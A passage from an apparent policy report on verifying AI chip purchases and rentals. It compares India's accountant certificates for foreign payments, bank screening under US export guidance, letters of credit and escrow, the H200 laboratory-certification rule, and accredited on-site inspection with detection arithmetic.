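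The answer could be different for a developer that reserves an entire cluster for months to train a large model, with no other customers on the machines. The High Court's point about exclusive disposal would be harder to apply, and the tax department might argue that the developer had leased equipment. If the department won that argument, Part C would apply, and the accountant could pick "Equipment Rental Charges" or "Lease Payment" from the 65 types of payment on Form 146.

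The argument might well fail, since even a customer with its own cluster does not usually take possession of the machines. KPMG (2026) reports a tribunal ruling on the software company Zoho that web hosting charges were not royalties, because the customer gained neither possession nor control of the equipment. The Delhi judges also quoted a Karnataka High Court decision that payments to AWS were not royalties, even though that court agreed they were like rent for infrastructure.

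The provider's home country may matter too. *ITAT Rules Domain Registration and web Hosting not Royalty Income* (Taxscan) explains that, since a 2012 amendment, Indian law can treat a payment as a royalty regardless of who possesses or controls the property, but that India's treaty with the United Arab Emirates has a narrower definition. *ITAT Holds IT, Infrastructure Allocations Not Taxable as Royalty under India-Belgium DTAA* (Kumari, 2025) describes a tribunal decision that payments to a Belgian company for IT infrastructure were not royalties because the treaty with Belgium does not mention the use of equipment. A provider in a country without a tax treaty with India would lack this protection. The Delhi judges also rejected the tax department's reading of domestic law, but most of their reasoning concerned the treaty.

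A cautious developer could pay for a certificate anyway, since Form 146 has space for an accountant to explain why a treaty removes the tax. Even without a certificate, an auditor may eventually check the payment. According to the tax website TaxGuru, clause 43 of India's new tax audit form requires auditors to verify the payments that a company has reported in Part D. However, the audit takes place after the payment, and possibly after the training run has ended.

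### What a copied rule would inherit

A compute rule that reused the Indian text would miss both of these purchases, because the need for a certificate depends on tax. When the judges in the Amazon case interpreted the word "royalty", they also settled whether an accountant has to look at a 54-million-dollar payment for computing power. A compute rule needs its own trigger, such as the total TPP of the chips bought or the number of chip-hours rented, which would not change when a court reinterprets a treaty.

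The sequence of steps would transfer more easily. The accountant files directly with the authority, the declaration includes the certificate's number, each certificate works only once, and the bank only has to look for one document. Part B, which lets a payer go to a tax official instead of an accountant, is also worth copying. A compute authority could use the same arrangement to have its own staff handle the largest orders and accountants handle the rest.

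The Indian fines would be far too low to deter a company placing a 300-million-dollar order for compute. An accountant who gives inaccurate information faces a fine of up to 10,000 rupees (roughly 100 dollars) per certificate, in addition to any discipline from the profession. A payer who files a false declaration, or none, faces a fine of up to 1 lakh rupees (roughly 1,000 dollars). In tax cases, the payer's bigger worry is the tax itself. When the home décor retailer Urban Ladder deducted nothing from its payments to AWS and other foreign companies, the tax department demanded the missing tax with interest, although the department lost in court. A compute rule would have no such tax bill to add to the fines.

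The Indian system also works poorly for orders that buyers pay for in stages. Each payment needs its own declaration, and each certificate supports only one declaration. The Income Tax Department acknowledges that the form is poorly suited to split payments and recurring charges. If a compute rule also required a certificate for each payment, a chip order with a deposit and two instalments would need three certificates, and all three could be accurate without any of them showing the size of the whole order. It would be better to certify the order once and include that certificate's number with every later payment.

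### China's filing for service payments

China also requires a document for some payments abroad, but does not involve an accountant. Under a 2013 announcement by its tax and foreign exchange authorities, a payer must file with the tax authority before making a single payment abroad of more than the equivalent of 50,000 dollars for services and certain other items. The bank checks that the payer has filed. Since 2021, one filing has been enough for repeated payments under the same contract, which avoids the problem that instalments cause in India.

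China's threshold is about nine times India's and applies to each payment rather than the year's total. A Chinese developer with a 54-million-dollar cloud bill from abroad would have to file whether or not the payment was taxable, as the Indian developer would. It would not have to file for imported chips, because the procedure does not cover payments for goods. Both countries' tax authorities leave out imported chips, probably because they can rarely tax a foreign seller's profit on exported goods and customs already collects duties at the border. A compute authority would give chip purchases priority over rentals, because a buyer still has the chips long after a rental would have ended.

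### What would have to change

For Form 146 to verify compute purchases, the accountant would have to certify different facts. The form's 65 types of payment include seismic data processing and winnings from horse races, but not cloud computing. It identifies the payer by name, address and tax number, but has no field for who owns the payer. A compute version would need to identify the buyer's beneficial owner, the site where the chips will run and the people who will use them, and the signed statement would have to cover those facts. The statement should also give the level of assurance, which the words "true and correct" do not specify.

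The exemption for imports would have to be removed, at least for AI chips. Removing it for all goods would overwhelm the tax department with declarations about unrelated goods. Form 146 already has a field for a Reserve Bank sub-code, so the Reserve Bank could create one for advanced chips, and Rule 220 could exclude payments with that sub-code from the exemption. However, payers choose their own codes, and some would choose the wrong one.

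Several other exemptions would need the same treatment. Code S0104 covers intermediary trade, in which an Indian firm buys goods in one foreign country and sells them in another without bringing them into India. Code S0003 covers investment in foreign subsidiaries, which might spend the money on compute. Businesses in India's International Financial Services Centres, special zones for finance, are exempt from Form 145 for untaxed payments and send their own quarterly reports. Purchases from Indian distributors and Indian cloud companies fall outside Rule 220, so they would need a separate rule for domestic payments.

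The form would also need to identify the chips. The model and quantity are in the contract, so an accountant could certify them before payment. The serial numbers may not exist yet, because a buyer who pays in advance may be paying for chips that the factory has not made. The accountant could therefore certify the order number, model and quantity before payment and the serial numbers after delivery. A customer that rents chips may never learn their serial numbers, so its accountant would need the provider to confirm the type of chip, the location of the cluster and the chip-hours sold.

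Finally, the authority would need customs data, but Rule 220 gives customs no role. If customs officers recorded the certificate number on each import, the authority could look for certified orders that never arrived and for chips that arrived without a certificate. Wasil and colleagues recommended a similar comparison of payments with imports. India already has part of what this would require, a Reserve Bank system that has let banks match import payments to customs records since 2016.

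Even with shared data, matching the records would take work. The Income Tax Department admits that Form 145 and the banks' quarterly reports often disagree because of typing errors, duplicate entries, corrected filings and exchange-rate changes between declaration and payment. It has begun to let payers send Form 145 to the bank electronically, which should reduce retyping. Exchange rates would not affect a count of chips. Rented compute never passes through customs, so the authority would have to compare the customer's certificate with the provider's billing records. In the example above, those records would be in the United States, and India would need the provider or the American government to share them.

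## What banks can see and stop when chips are paid for

The second premise of the scheme is that the money or the chips pass a point where somebody can hold them. For the money, that would be a bank. Banks already help to enforce export controls, but mostly without stopping or delaying payments. An Indian bank must receive a form before it sends certain payments abroad, but no American rule requires anything similar before a bank sends $300 million for 10,000 H100s.

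A bank can respond to a doubtful purchase by refusing to pay until it receives a specified document (a release condition), by screening the names on the payment against lists of restricted parties as it passes through, or by paying and reporting its suspicions afterwards. Beyond the general duties to stop any payment involving someone under Treasury sanctions and not to knowingly finance an illegal export, American law requires only the report for AI chips. BIS recommends screening against a few lists, and no rule requires a bank to ask for a certificate or an export licence before an ordinary payment for chips.

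### The guidance of October 2024

General Prohibition 10 bans knowingly financing an illegal export. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the ban applies to banks in every country. They may not finance or service an item covered by American export rules if they know that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness if a bank deliberately avoids the facts.

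The guidance changed no regulation, but in it BIS said for the first time that it intended to hold banks liable, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *US Commerce Department Announces Long Anticipated Export Control Enforcement Warning* (2024). The civil fine can reach about 360,000 dollars per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the order of 10,000 chips, the maximum fine would be 600 million dollars. Individuals who knowingly break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

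BIS wants banks to check customers when they open an account and regularly afterwards. The bank should compare each customer with BIS's lists, including the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods. A listed company may still have a bank account, but the bank should treat it as high-risk. If the company also trades in goods covered by the export rules, the bank should ask it to certify its own controls as sufficient to comply with them.

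Banks should also review payments for warning signs, but BIS does not expect them to do this before paying, because they will rarely have enough information. Four signs are serious enough to suggest a high probability of evasion:

- A customer refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or the company's ownership.
- The name of a party matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A company shares premises with a listed party, or uses an address that BIS has identified as a high diversion risk.
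- A payment due from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

A bank that finds one of these signs after paying, and cannot resolve it, should refuse future transactions with the same parties. This works best against a smuggler who buys repeatedly, because a front company set up to place a single order for 10,000 chips may never make another payment.

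BIS recommends screening before payment only for cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports, and only against the Denied Persons List, certain military-intelligence organisations and parts of the Entity List. Those parts include companies marked with "footnote 4", which BIS has used for Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing and advanced chips. If a name matches, BIS advises the bank to hold the payment until it can determine that the export is authorised or falls outside the rules.

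However, the bank has to screen only the names it learns in the ordinary course of business, and BIS does not expect it to ask for more. Suppose a Malaysian front company orders the chips for a listed Chinese laboratory. The payment message names the Malaysian company and the server seller, and neither is on a list. Unless the bank has some other reason for suspicion, the $300 million payment will go through.

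A bank can also resolve a match by confirming that the export has a licence. BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy. If the customer supplies an application number, the bank can check the application's status in an online tracking system. Relying on the customer's documents is risky because sanctions evaders forge them. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Iranian Aviation Alert* describes a US Treasury warning from September 2026 that Iranian networks buying aircraft and parts may use false BIS licences.

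A compute certificate could avoid this problem if the attestor filed it directly with the authority, as Indian accountants do. The buyer would then have no paper to forge. The bank would enter the certificate's number, the amount and the seller's name on the authority's website and learn only whether they matched the filing.

### What happens to a bank's suspicions

American banks report suspicious payments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They generally have 30 days to file after detecting one, and they are not allowed to tell the customer. Filing a report does not in itself stop the payment. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

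FinCEN and BIS ask banks to put a code in the few reports that concern exports so that the agencies can find them. Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023) describes the code introduced in November 2023 for suspected evasion of export controls unrelated to Russia. The notice introducing it listed 13 warning signs and named advanced semiconductors among the goods of concern. AI chips have not been a prominent subject since then, and none of the 12 alerts and analyses that FinCEN lists for fiscal 2025 is about them.

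The best figures concern an earlier code for exports to Russia. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* found 333 suspicious-activity reports that used this code between June 2022 and July 2023, describing almost $1 billion of suspicious activity. Those reports were roughly one in every 14,000 filed in a year.

Those few reports seem to have been useful. In May 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said one in three reports had been "directly useful and actioned by us in some way", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). If that rate held for all 333, about 110 led to some action. Axelrod was describing his own agency's programme, and "actioned" covers much more than prosecution. In a FinCEN announcement, he said BIS had used the reports to start investigations and add companies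 to the Entity List. FinCEN also mentions detentions and seizures of goods but does not count them.

Axelrod's rate also leaves out the illegal exports that no bank noticed. If banks reported only one blatant case a year and BIS acted on it, the rate would be 100%. A better measure would be the share of export investigations that began with a bank's report. FinCEN's annual review doesn't give that figure, but it gives a similar one for IRS criminal investigators. Of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% originated from a filing under the bank reporting laws, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious-activity report.

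The Russian reports also show how little a bank can learn from a payment. In most cases the transaction details did not specify the exported item, so banks worked out what their customers sold from account records, internet research or the occasional invoice. One American maker of parts for fluid systems received payments from Russia until October 2022, and then from a company in Central Asia. Each payment could have been innocent, but the change of payer raised suspicion. A bank might notice a similar change if a server maker's Chinese customers disappeared after a new export rule and an unknown Malaysian company began to buy in similar quantities, though the first servers might already have shipped by then.

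### Letters of credit

Traders have long used letters of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents the documents listed in the letter. If a developer bought 10,000 H100s this way, the letter might call for an invoice, an air waybill and an inspection certificate. The seller would ship the chips, collect the documents and present them, usually through its own bank. If the documents complied with the letter, the buyer's bank would have to pay, even if the buyer had changed its mind.

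Most letters of credit follow the *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (UCP 600), a set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce. Under Article 5, banks deal with documents and not with the goods they describe. The bank has up to five banking days to check that the documents appear to match the letter of credit and do not contradict one another. It does not inspect the goods, and it is not liable if a convincing document turns out to be false. American law lets a bank refuse payment over a forged document but does not require it to look for forgeries.

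The bank therefore depends entirely on the attestor. Adding a bank makes the certificate harder to ignore, but it doesn't make the certificate more accurate. If an accountant wrongly certifies that a buyer has no Chinese parent company, the bank will pay as if the certificate were true.

If a letter of credit asks for a certificate from an "independent" or "qualified" person, UCP 600 allows anyone except the seller to issue it. If the letter also fails to specify the certificate's contents, the bank will accept any certificate that appears to serve its purpose. A compute rule would therefore need to name a register of approved attestors and the exact conclusion the certificate must contain.

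The inspection certificate required by an ordinary letter of credit also protects the buyer, who worries that the seller will ship inferior goods. An export authority worries instead that the buyer is lying about itself, which the seller may be unable to tell. It would make more sense for the buyer's bank to require a certificate about the buyer before issuing the letter of credit. A seller that insisted on a letter of credit would then keep the chips until that certificate existed.

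The authority would also have to forbid waivers, because when the documents do not comply, the bank may ask the buyer whether to go ahead anyway. That is sensible if the condition protects the buyer, but a buyer would readily waive a condition meant to restrain it.

Even a payment with a full set of documents can conceal the end user. Export Compliance Daily lists as a warning sign a shipment addressed to the bank that issued the letter of credit, with no mention of the real end user in the invoice or other papers. Still, a bank that finances trade has far more to examine than one that handles a simple transfer. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that such banks may see end-use certificates and export documents.

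### Escrow and loans

In escrow, an agent holds the buyer's money and releases it as the parties meet agreed conditions. This suits a chip order because an attestor can check different facts at different times. For the $300 million order, the agent could release $90 million after an accountant certified the contract and the buyer's ownership, $180 million after the serial numbers were checked on delivery, and $30 million after the chips were counted at the declared site.

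The last payment would give the seller a reason to care where the chips went. If the count never took place, the buyer would lose nothing, because it would already have the chips, but the seller would be 30 million dollars short. The seller might so avoid buyers who seemed unlikely to let an inspector in. As with a letter of credit, the two companies could agree to change the conditions unless a public rule prevented them.

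Lenders to large construction projects use a similar method. They pay out the loan in stages, called draws, and commonly require an independent engineer to certify progress before each one. In a data centre, the engineer might certify that the power supply works or that the servers are in their racks. Terms vary by loan, and a certificate about the building may not include a chip count.

A lender has a stronger motive to check than a bank that only passes on a payment. If it lends $200 million against the chips and the borrower ships them to China, it may lose its collateral. It might well pay to have the chips recounted every year, which would catch later resales that a certificate issued at purchase cannot. But a lender has less reason to ask who is renting the chips if the borrower pays on time, and a buyer with enough cash has no lender to check on it.

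### Should banks do more?

In a press release about the guidance, BIS (2024) quoted Axelrod's argument for involving banks: "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction". The argument is stronger for AI chips than for most goods, because the orders are large and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Banks also have departments that check customers, and they have a lot to lose if they anger the American authorities.

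Fazzi's *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Financial Intelligence* compares British and Swiss law as of September 2025. British banks must report suspected violations of trade sanctions, a duty Swiss banks do not have. Fazzi considers these reports a valuable and effective source of intelligence. Neither country has an equivalent duty in its export control law. Suspected export control violations reach the government through money-laundering reports, a route he finds prone to inefficiencies. A reporting duty designed for export controls would probably produce better leads, but the payment could still go ahead.

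The main difficulty with asking banks to do more is that they know little about what a payment is for. The law firm Davis Polk points out that banks often have information about the goods in trade finance, but the 2024 guidance also covers other payments. For an ordinary transfer, the bank may see only the parties, the amount and a short reference such as an invoice number, which doesn't show whether the buyer is getting H100s or office computers.

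Recent US policy is unlikely to help. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a proposal to collect identifying information on smaller international transfers. The proposal would have made little difference to a 300-million-dollar payment, but it might have helped to trace one split into many small transfers. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) covers a final rule of August 2026 that permanently exempts American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN had first introduced the exemption in March 2025. Investigators therefore have no such report against which to check the declared owner of an American front company.

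The same newsletter describes proposals for American regulators to focus more on "significant or systemic" failures in banks' anti-money-laundering controls and less on isolated ones. One missed chip order might well count as isolated. Liability under General Prohibition 10 is separate, so a bank could satisfy its banking regulator and still be fined over the chips.

Clifford Chance doubts that most banks have the knowledge of export controls that the guidance assumes. Whether a server needs a licence can depend on the TPP of its chips, its destination and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Training thousands of bank employees to judge this would be expensive. With a certificate, the attestor would make the judgement and the bank would only have to check a number.

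Banks that had to rely on their own judgement would also stop many legitimate purchases. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 payments to server sellers are for diverted chips, and that the warning signs flag 80% of those but also 5% of the legitimate payments. The bank would stop 80 payments for diverted chips and 495 legitimate ones, so about six in seven of the payments it stopped would be legitimate. These rates are invented for illustration, but the problem will arise whenever honest buyers greatly outnumber smugglers. Since the fine can be twice the value of the deal, a cautious bank might refuse to serve server companies in countries such as Malaysia. A certificate rule would delay every buyer a little, but honest buyers could get their payments released by producing the certificate.

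Neither approach works if the payment avoids cooperating banks. General Prohibition 10 applies to banks everywhere, but the United States has little leverage over a bank that does no business in dollars. It has more control over dollar payments because they often pass through an American bank, even when the buyer and seller are both abroad. FinCEN found that many payments for goods going to Russia had taken this route. A manufacturer's first sale of AI chips is likely to involve a bank that has reason to follow American law. If a Chinese reseller then sells the same chips for yuan to a Chinese developer, both companies can use Chinese banks.

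A bank's refusal can also come too late. Many sellers ship first and give the buyer 30 or 60 days to pay, so the chips may be running before the bank receives the payment order. Rented chips can be in use even sooner. If a cloud provider billed monthly for the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, the first bill, for 18 million dollars, would arrive after 30 days, about a day after the training run had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the bank then refused the payment, the provider would go unpaid, but the training would already have happened. For purchases and rentals on credit, the release condition has to apply before the seller delivers the chips or the provider opens access to them.

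## A certificate before chips are shipped, and inspection afterwards

A seller can hold back chips even when no bank can hold back the money, as in a sale on credit. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has required an independent laboratory to certify H200s before an exporter may ship them to China. The H200 is an Nvidia chip with about the same processing speed as the H100 and faster memory. This certification requirement is the closest known rule to a compute certificate with a release condition.

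### What the exporter certifies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse applications to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, is within both limits. The exporter must also supply a set of certifications or commit to supplying them before export. Otherwise, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the application.

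| What BIS wants to know | Who vouches for it before export |
|---|---|
| The chip's speed, memory and connections | Independent laboratory |
| American customers will not have to wait longer for chips | Exporter |
| Exports to China stay within the 50% cap | Exporter, with evidence |
| No military user or listed company will get access | Exporter |
| How the buyer checks its own customers | Exporter, from the buyer's description |
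| Who will use the chips remotely | Exporter, from the buyer's list |
| How the buyer guards the site | Exporter |

The buyer must describe the know-your-customer procedures that will keep military users and companies on the Entity List from using the chips over the internet. It must also name the remote customers it intends to serve that are based, or have parent companies based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean naming nearly all its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to users the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. The rule does not require anyone to visit the buyer or speak to its customers.

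The volume cap limits the total TPP exported to China and Macau to 50% of the TPP that American customers have received for use in the United States. Both totals are specific to a product, and the count runs from its first commercial sale in the US to the date of the application. If the example order of 10,000 chips were for H200s, an exporter could ship it only once American customers had received at least 20,000. The introduction to the rule states the cap in shipments instead of TPP, which gives the same result when the chips are identical. Splitting an order among several buyers would not avoid the cap, because it applies to the product's combined sales. But it sets no limit for any one buyer, so a single Chinese developer could in principle take the whole allowance.

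An accountant could certify compliance with the cap from the exporter's sales records and check the buyer's ownership against a company register, but the rule leaves both tasks to the exporter. BIS intends to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It predicted about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling in total, or 17 minutes per application, which suggests that it didn't expect exporters to do much extra work for the application itself.

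### What the laboratory tests

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another country under an American arms embargo may control it. It must not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, or gain anything from the export except its fee.

The laboratory measures the chip's TPP, memory speed, the speed of its connections to other chips and the amount of memory packaged with the processor. Each must be at or below the figure in the licence application. This guards against an exporter shipping a faster chip under a slower one's name, which matters because Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips are still barred from China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the test as verifying "performance and security"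 in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). However, the regulation lists no security feature for the laboratory to examine and nothing about the buyer, so the certificate could be accurate even if every statement about who will use the chips were false.

The laboratory has to review every shipment, but it may test a representative sample that it chooses instead of every chip. The rule does not set the size of the sample. If a fraction p of the chips are not what the exporter claims and the laboratory tests n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is roughly:

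1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 chips, or 5%, are a more powerful model. Testing 59 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 50 are wrong, the chance falls to about 26%, and the laboratory would need to test nearly 600 chips to raise it to 95%. A compute rule should therefore state how many wrong chips the authority is prepared to miss.

The exporter passes the laboratory's certificate on to BIS. That is less safe than the Indian arrangement, in which the accountant files directly with the authority. Under the American rule, the exporter also doesn't have to wait for BIS to reply after submitting the certificate. BIS does have a strong sanction against a bad laboratory. It can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use that laboratory then can't use the case-by-case policy until they name another.

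TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the United States, where they are tested, before they can go to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the United States charges a 25% tariff on them as they enter. On a $300 million order, that could come to $75 million, which must be far more than the test costs.

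### How many chips have left under the rule

There is no known official count of H200s exported to China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Exports then seem to have grown quickly. Nvidia sold licensed chips worth 2.4 billion dollars to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200 and weaker chips. At 30,000 dollars per chip, that revenue would equal at most 80,000 H200s.

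The same article cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips would count as exported. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sale of chips that its customers can't collect, or the figure may be too high. Total exports could be anywhere from tens of thousands of chips to more than 600,000, even though every shipment needs a licence and a certificate.

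Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips and has restricted imports. The main obstacle to these sales was therefore the Chinese government, and the rule has been used in practice for only a few months.

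### A consultant on site and a list of approved customers

An individual BIS licence can also carry conditions that continue after delivery. Such conditions apply to the AI chips in Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department has approved an outside firm, Alvarez & Marsal, as the site's "third-party security consultant" to verify the university's compliance. The best description of this role is the firm's own paper, *Verifying the Stack* (2026). The paper discloses the firm's interest and recommends making such oversight a regular part of large AI exports, which would bring firms like Alvarez & Marsal more business.

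The paper argues for continuous checks instead of point-in-time audits. It recommends that the operator keep an inventory of chips by serial number from procurement until they are scrapped. The operator should also approve users project by project, screen their affiliations, control the export of trained models and report problems to the government, with an independent firm checking all this throughout. KAUST adapted an existing research committee that had been evaluating computing projects since 2009.

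Alvarez & Marsal's main evidence for success is that Shaheen III met its timetable and ranked 22nd among the world's supercomputers in June 2026. This shows that scientists can work under the controls, but the paper reports no test of whether the consultant would catch a forbidden user. The firm also concedes that KAUST and G42, an Abu Dhabi company with a similar arrangement, had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences. A typical large programme starting from nothing should expect to need 12 to 36 months and a single-digit percentage of its total cost. On a $500 million project, even 2% would be $10 million. That might be reasonable for a national computing centre, but a heavy burden on a company that wanted to add a few racks of servers.

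Nvidia also vets buyers itself, according to a Financial Times story that Nair relays in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. The company had drawn up a "white list" of Asian customers who had passed tougher checks. Its staff visit data centres, verify contracts and interview the people who will use the chips. More than half of the previous customers failed the first review and came off the list, particularly "neo-clouds", young companies that rent out AI chips. They can reapply after making changes. The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

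If the report is accurate, Nvidia's staff do more to find out who will use the chips than the H200 rule requires of anyone. Nvidia can also enforce the result immediately by refusing to sell. But it approves customers rather than individual orders, so a company that passed in June could change its business by December and still be on the list. Nvidia also profits from each sale, so its check is not equivalent to an independent certificate. Nvidia gave up many customers, which suggests that pressure from Washington had some effect. The Commerce Department reportedly provides oversight and political backing.

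### Why the certificate goes stale

The laboratory's findings stay true for as long as the chip works, because an H200's specifications do not change in transit, but statements about the buyer can become false within weeks. A cloud company constantly gains and loses customers, so its list of remote users is accurate only for the day it was written. The undertaking not to pass on model weights concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Chips that sit in a warehouse for months may need a new buyer before they reach the declared site.

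The H200 rule does not provide for an outsider to return after export and check any of this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that customer checks in general can work well for screening a purchaser before export but are no use for monitoring one afterwards. It recommends methods that exporters, auditors or BIS could put in place within about a year, including on-site inspection.

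### Accredited inspectors

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a separate IAPS proposal by Grunewald, suggests requiring importers of certain goods to hire an inspection firm accredited by BIS. The firm would submit an audit plan for approval, visit sites at random and report any sign of diversion. For AI chips, an inspector would compare the number of servers with the number expected and examine a few more closely. BIS could write the requirement into a licence, or waive the need for a licence if the importer hired an auditor. No such accreditation system exists yet.

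Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited sites with more chips more often. He estimates the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' price.

The arithmetic is plausible under fairly simple assumptions. Seventy visits a month is 420 in six months. Suppose auditors choose each visit at random, with the odds proportional to the number of chips at a site. Then:

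chance of at least one visit = 1 − e^(−420 × the site's share of the million chips)

| Chips at the site | Expected visits in six months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 7,100 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.042 | 4% |

So the 95% is right for a site with about 7,100 chips, provided that a visit always reveals a diversion, but it is much too high for smaller sites. Auditors could improve these odds by planning their visits. If a million chips were spread over 80 sites of 10,000 chips and 400 sites of 500, visits chosen at random in proportion to site size would have about an 83% chance of reaching the site of a randomly picked chip. Visiting every large site once and using the other 340 visits on different small sites would raise that to 97%. With thousands of small sites, no plan for 420 visits could reach 95% unless those sites held very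 few of the chips.

Operators can predict planned inspections. If auditors visit each site once every half-year, an operator visited in January can be fairly sure of no other visit before July. Making some repeat visits at random would remove that certainty.

Grunewald's cost estimate implies about 3,000 dollars for each of 840 visits a year, which seems low for sending technically qualified inspectors abroad. It also implies a price of 50,000 dollars a chip. At the 30,000 dollars used for the example order, the annual cost of inspection would be about 0.008% of the chips' price. For that order of 10,000 chips, the estimate comes to 25,000 dollars a year. Inspection would still be affordable if each visit cost ten times as much, since the total for a million chips would be 25 million dollars a year, less than 0.1% of their price.

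Speed is a bigger problem than cost. At 4.2 visits in six months, a 10,000-chip site would wait about six weeks on average for the next inspector. If the buyer had moved all its H100s elsewhere and immediately run them at 40% of their peak speed, the chips could have done about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by then, more than the EU's threshold. The inspector would find the chips gone but could not recover them. Inspection works by making the next purchase harder and by giving a company with an honest business something to lose. Like a bank's refusal of later payments, it does little against a front company set up for one order, so the check before shipment still matters.

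### Small sites and staged visits

Smugglers would prefer sites that auditors rarely visit, so the detection rate for diverted chips could be far lower than the average for all chips. If a smuggler divided 10,000 chips among 100 small sites and diverted them all, the auditors would expect to make 4.2 visits to those sites in six months, giving them the same 98.5% chance of at least one visit as with a single large site. But one visit would reveal only 100 missing chips, and the auditors would learn of the rest only if they knew that the sites had a common owner. If the smuggler diverted chips from just one of the small sites, the chance of a visit there would be 4%. To close this gap, an authority could set a minimum number of visits for small sites, or give extra weight to new companies and to buyers with no obvious use for their chips.

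A visit may also fail to reveal that chips are missing, because the operator might have filled racks with dummy servers. Prosecutors in American smuggling cases allege that this has happened. Suppose 10,000 chips are housed in 1,250 servers and the operator has replaced 1% of the servers with dummies. A count would show the expected number of servers, and an inspector who opened 20 at random would have only about a 19% chance of finding a dummy. If 10% were dummies, the chance would be 88%.

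More visits help only if a trick that fools the auditors on one visit might fail on the next. If staging fooled half of all visits at random, the 95% chance of detection for a 7,100-chip site would fall to about 78%, and doubling the number of visits would restore it. If the same trick worked every time, doubling the visits would add cost without improving detection. Inspectors can counter staging by arriving at short notice, choosing the servers on the spot, and reading each chip's identity electronically instead of from a label. Inspectors from different firms would also need to share serial numbers, because otherwise an operator with two sites and two auditors could show both auditors the same chips.

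Avellar considers visits too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports, which does not fit well with Grunewald's estimate. Both papers come from the same institute, so the disagreement is probably about what counts as routine. A cheaper option is a video call in which the auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. Avellar warns that this is easier to fake than a physical visit, for instance with AI-generated video.

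### What BIS manages now

According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on foreign users, covering all the goods it controls. One officer covers both Southeast Asia and Australasia. Under his proposal, two million AI chips would need 1,680 visits a year, more than BIS now makes for all controlled goods. The government has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar doubts that this would make up the shortfall.

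The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that American exporters made about 9.35 million shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and that BIS selected 642 of them for a check after delivery. That is about one in 14,600. Most of the shipments were presumably harmless, so this very low rate is not a failure in itself.

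BIS did not always complete the few checks that it had approved. The auditors found 99 still open in its computer system, including 23, for goods worth $1.75 million, that officers had never carried out. The other 76 had passed the agency's own deadlines, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, staff had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list and had not opened leads for investigators in five cases. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because the system can't send reminders, so someone has to open each record to see whether it is overdue.

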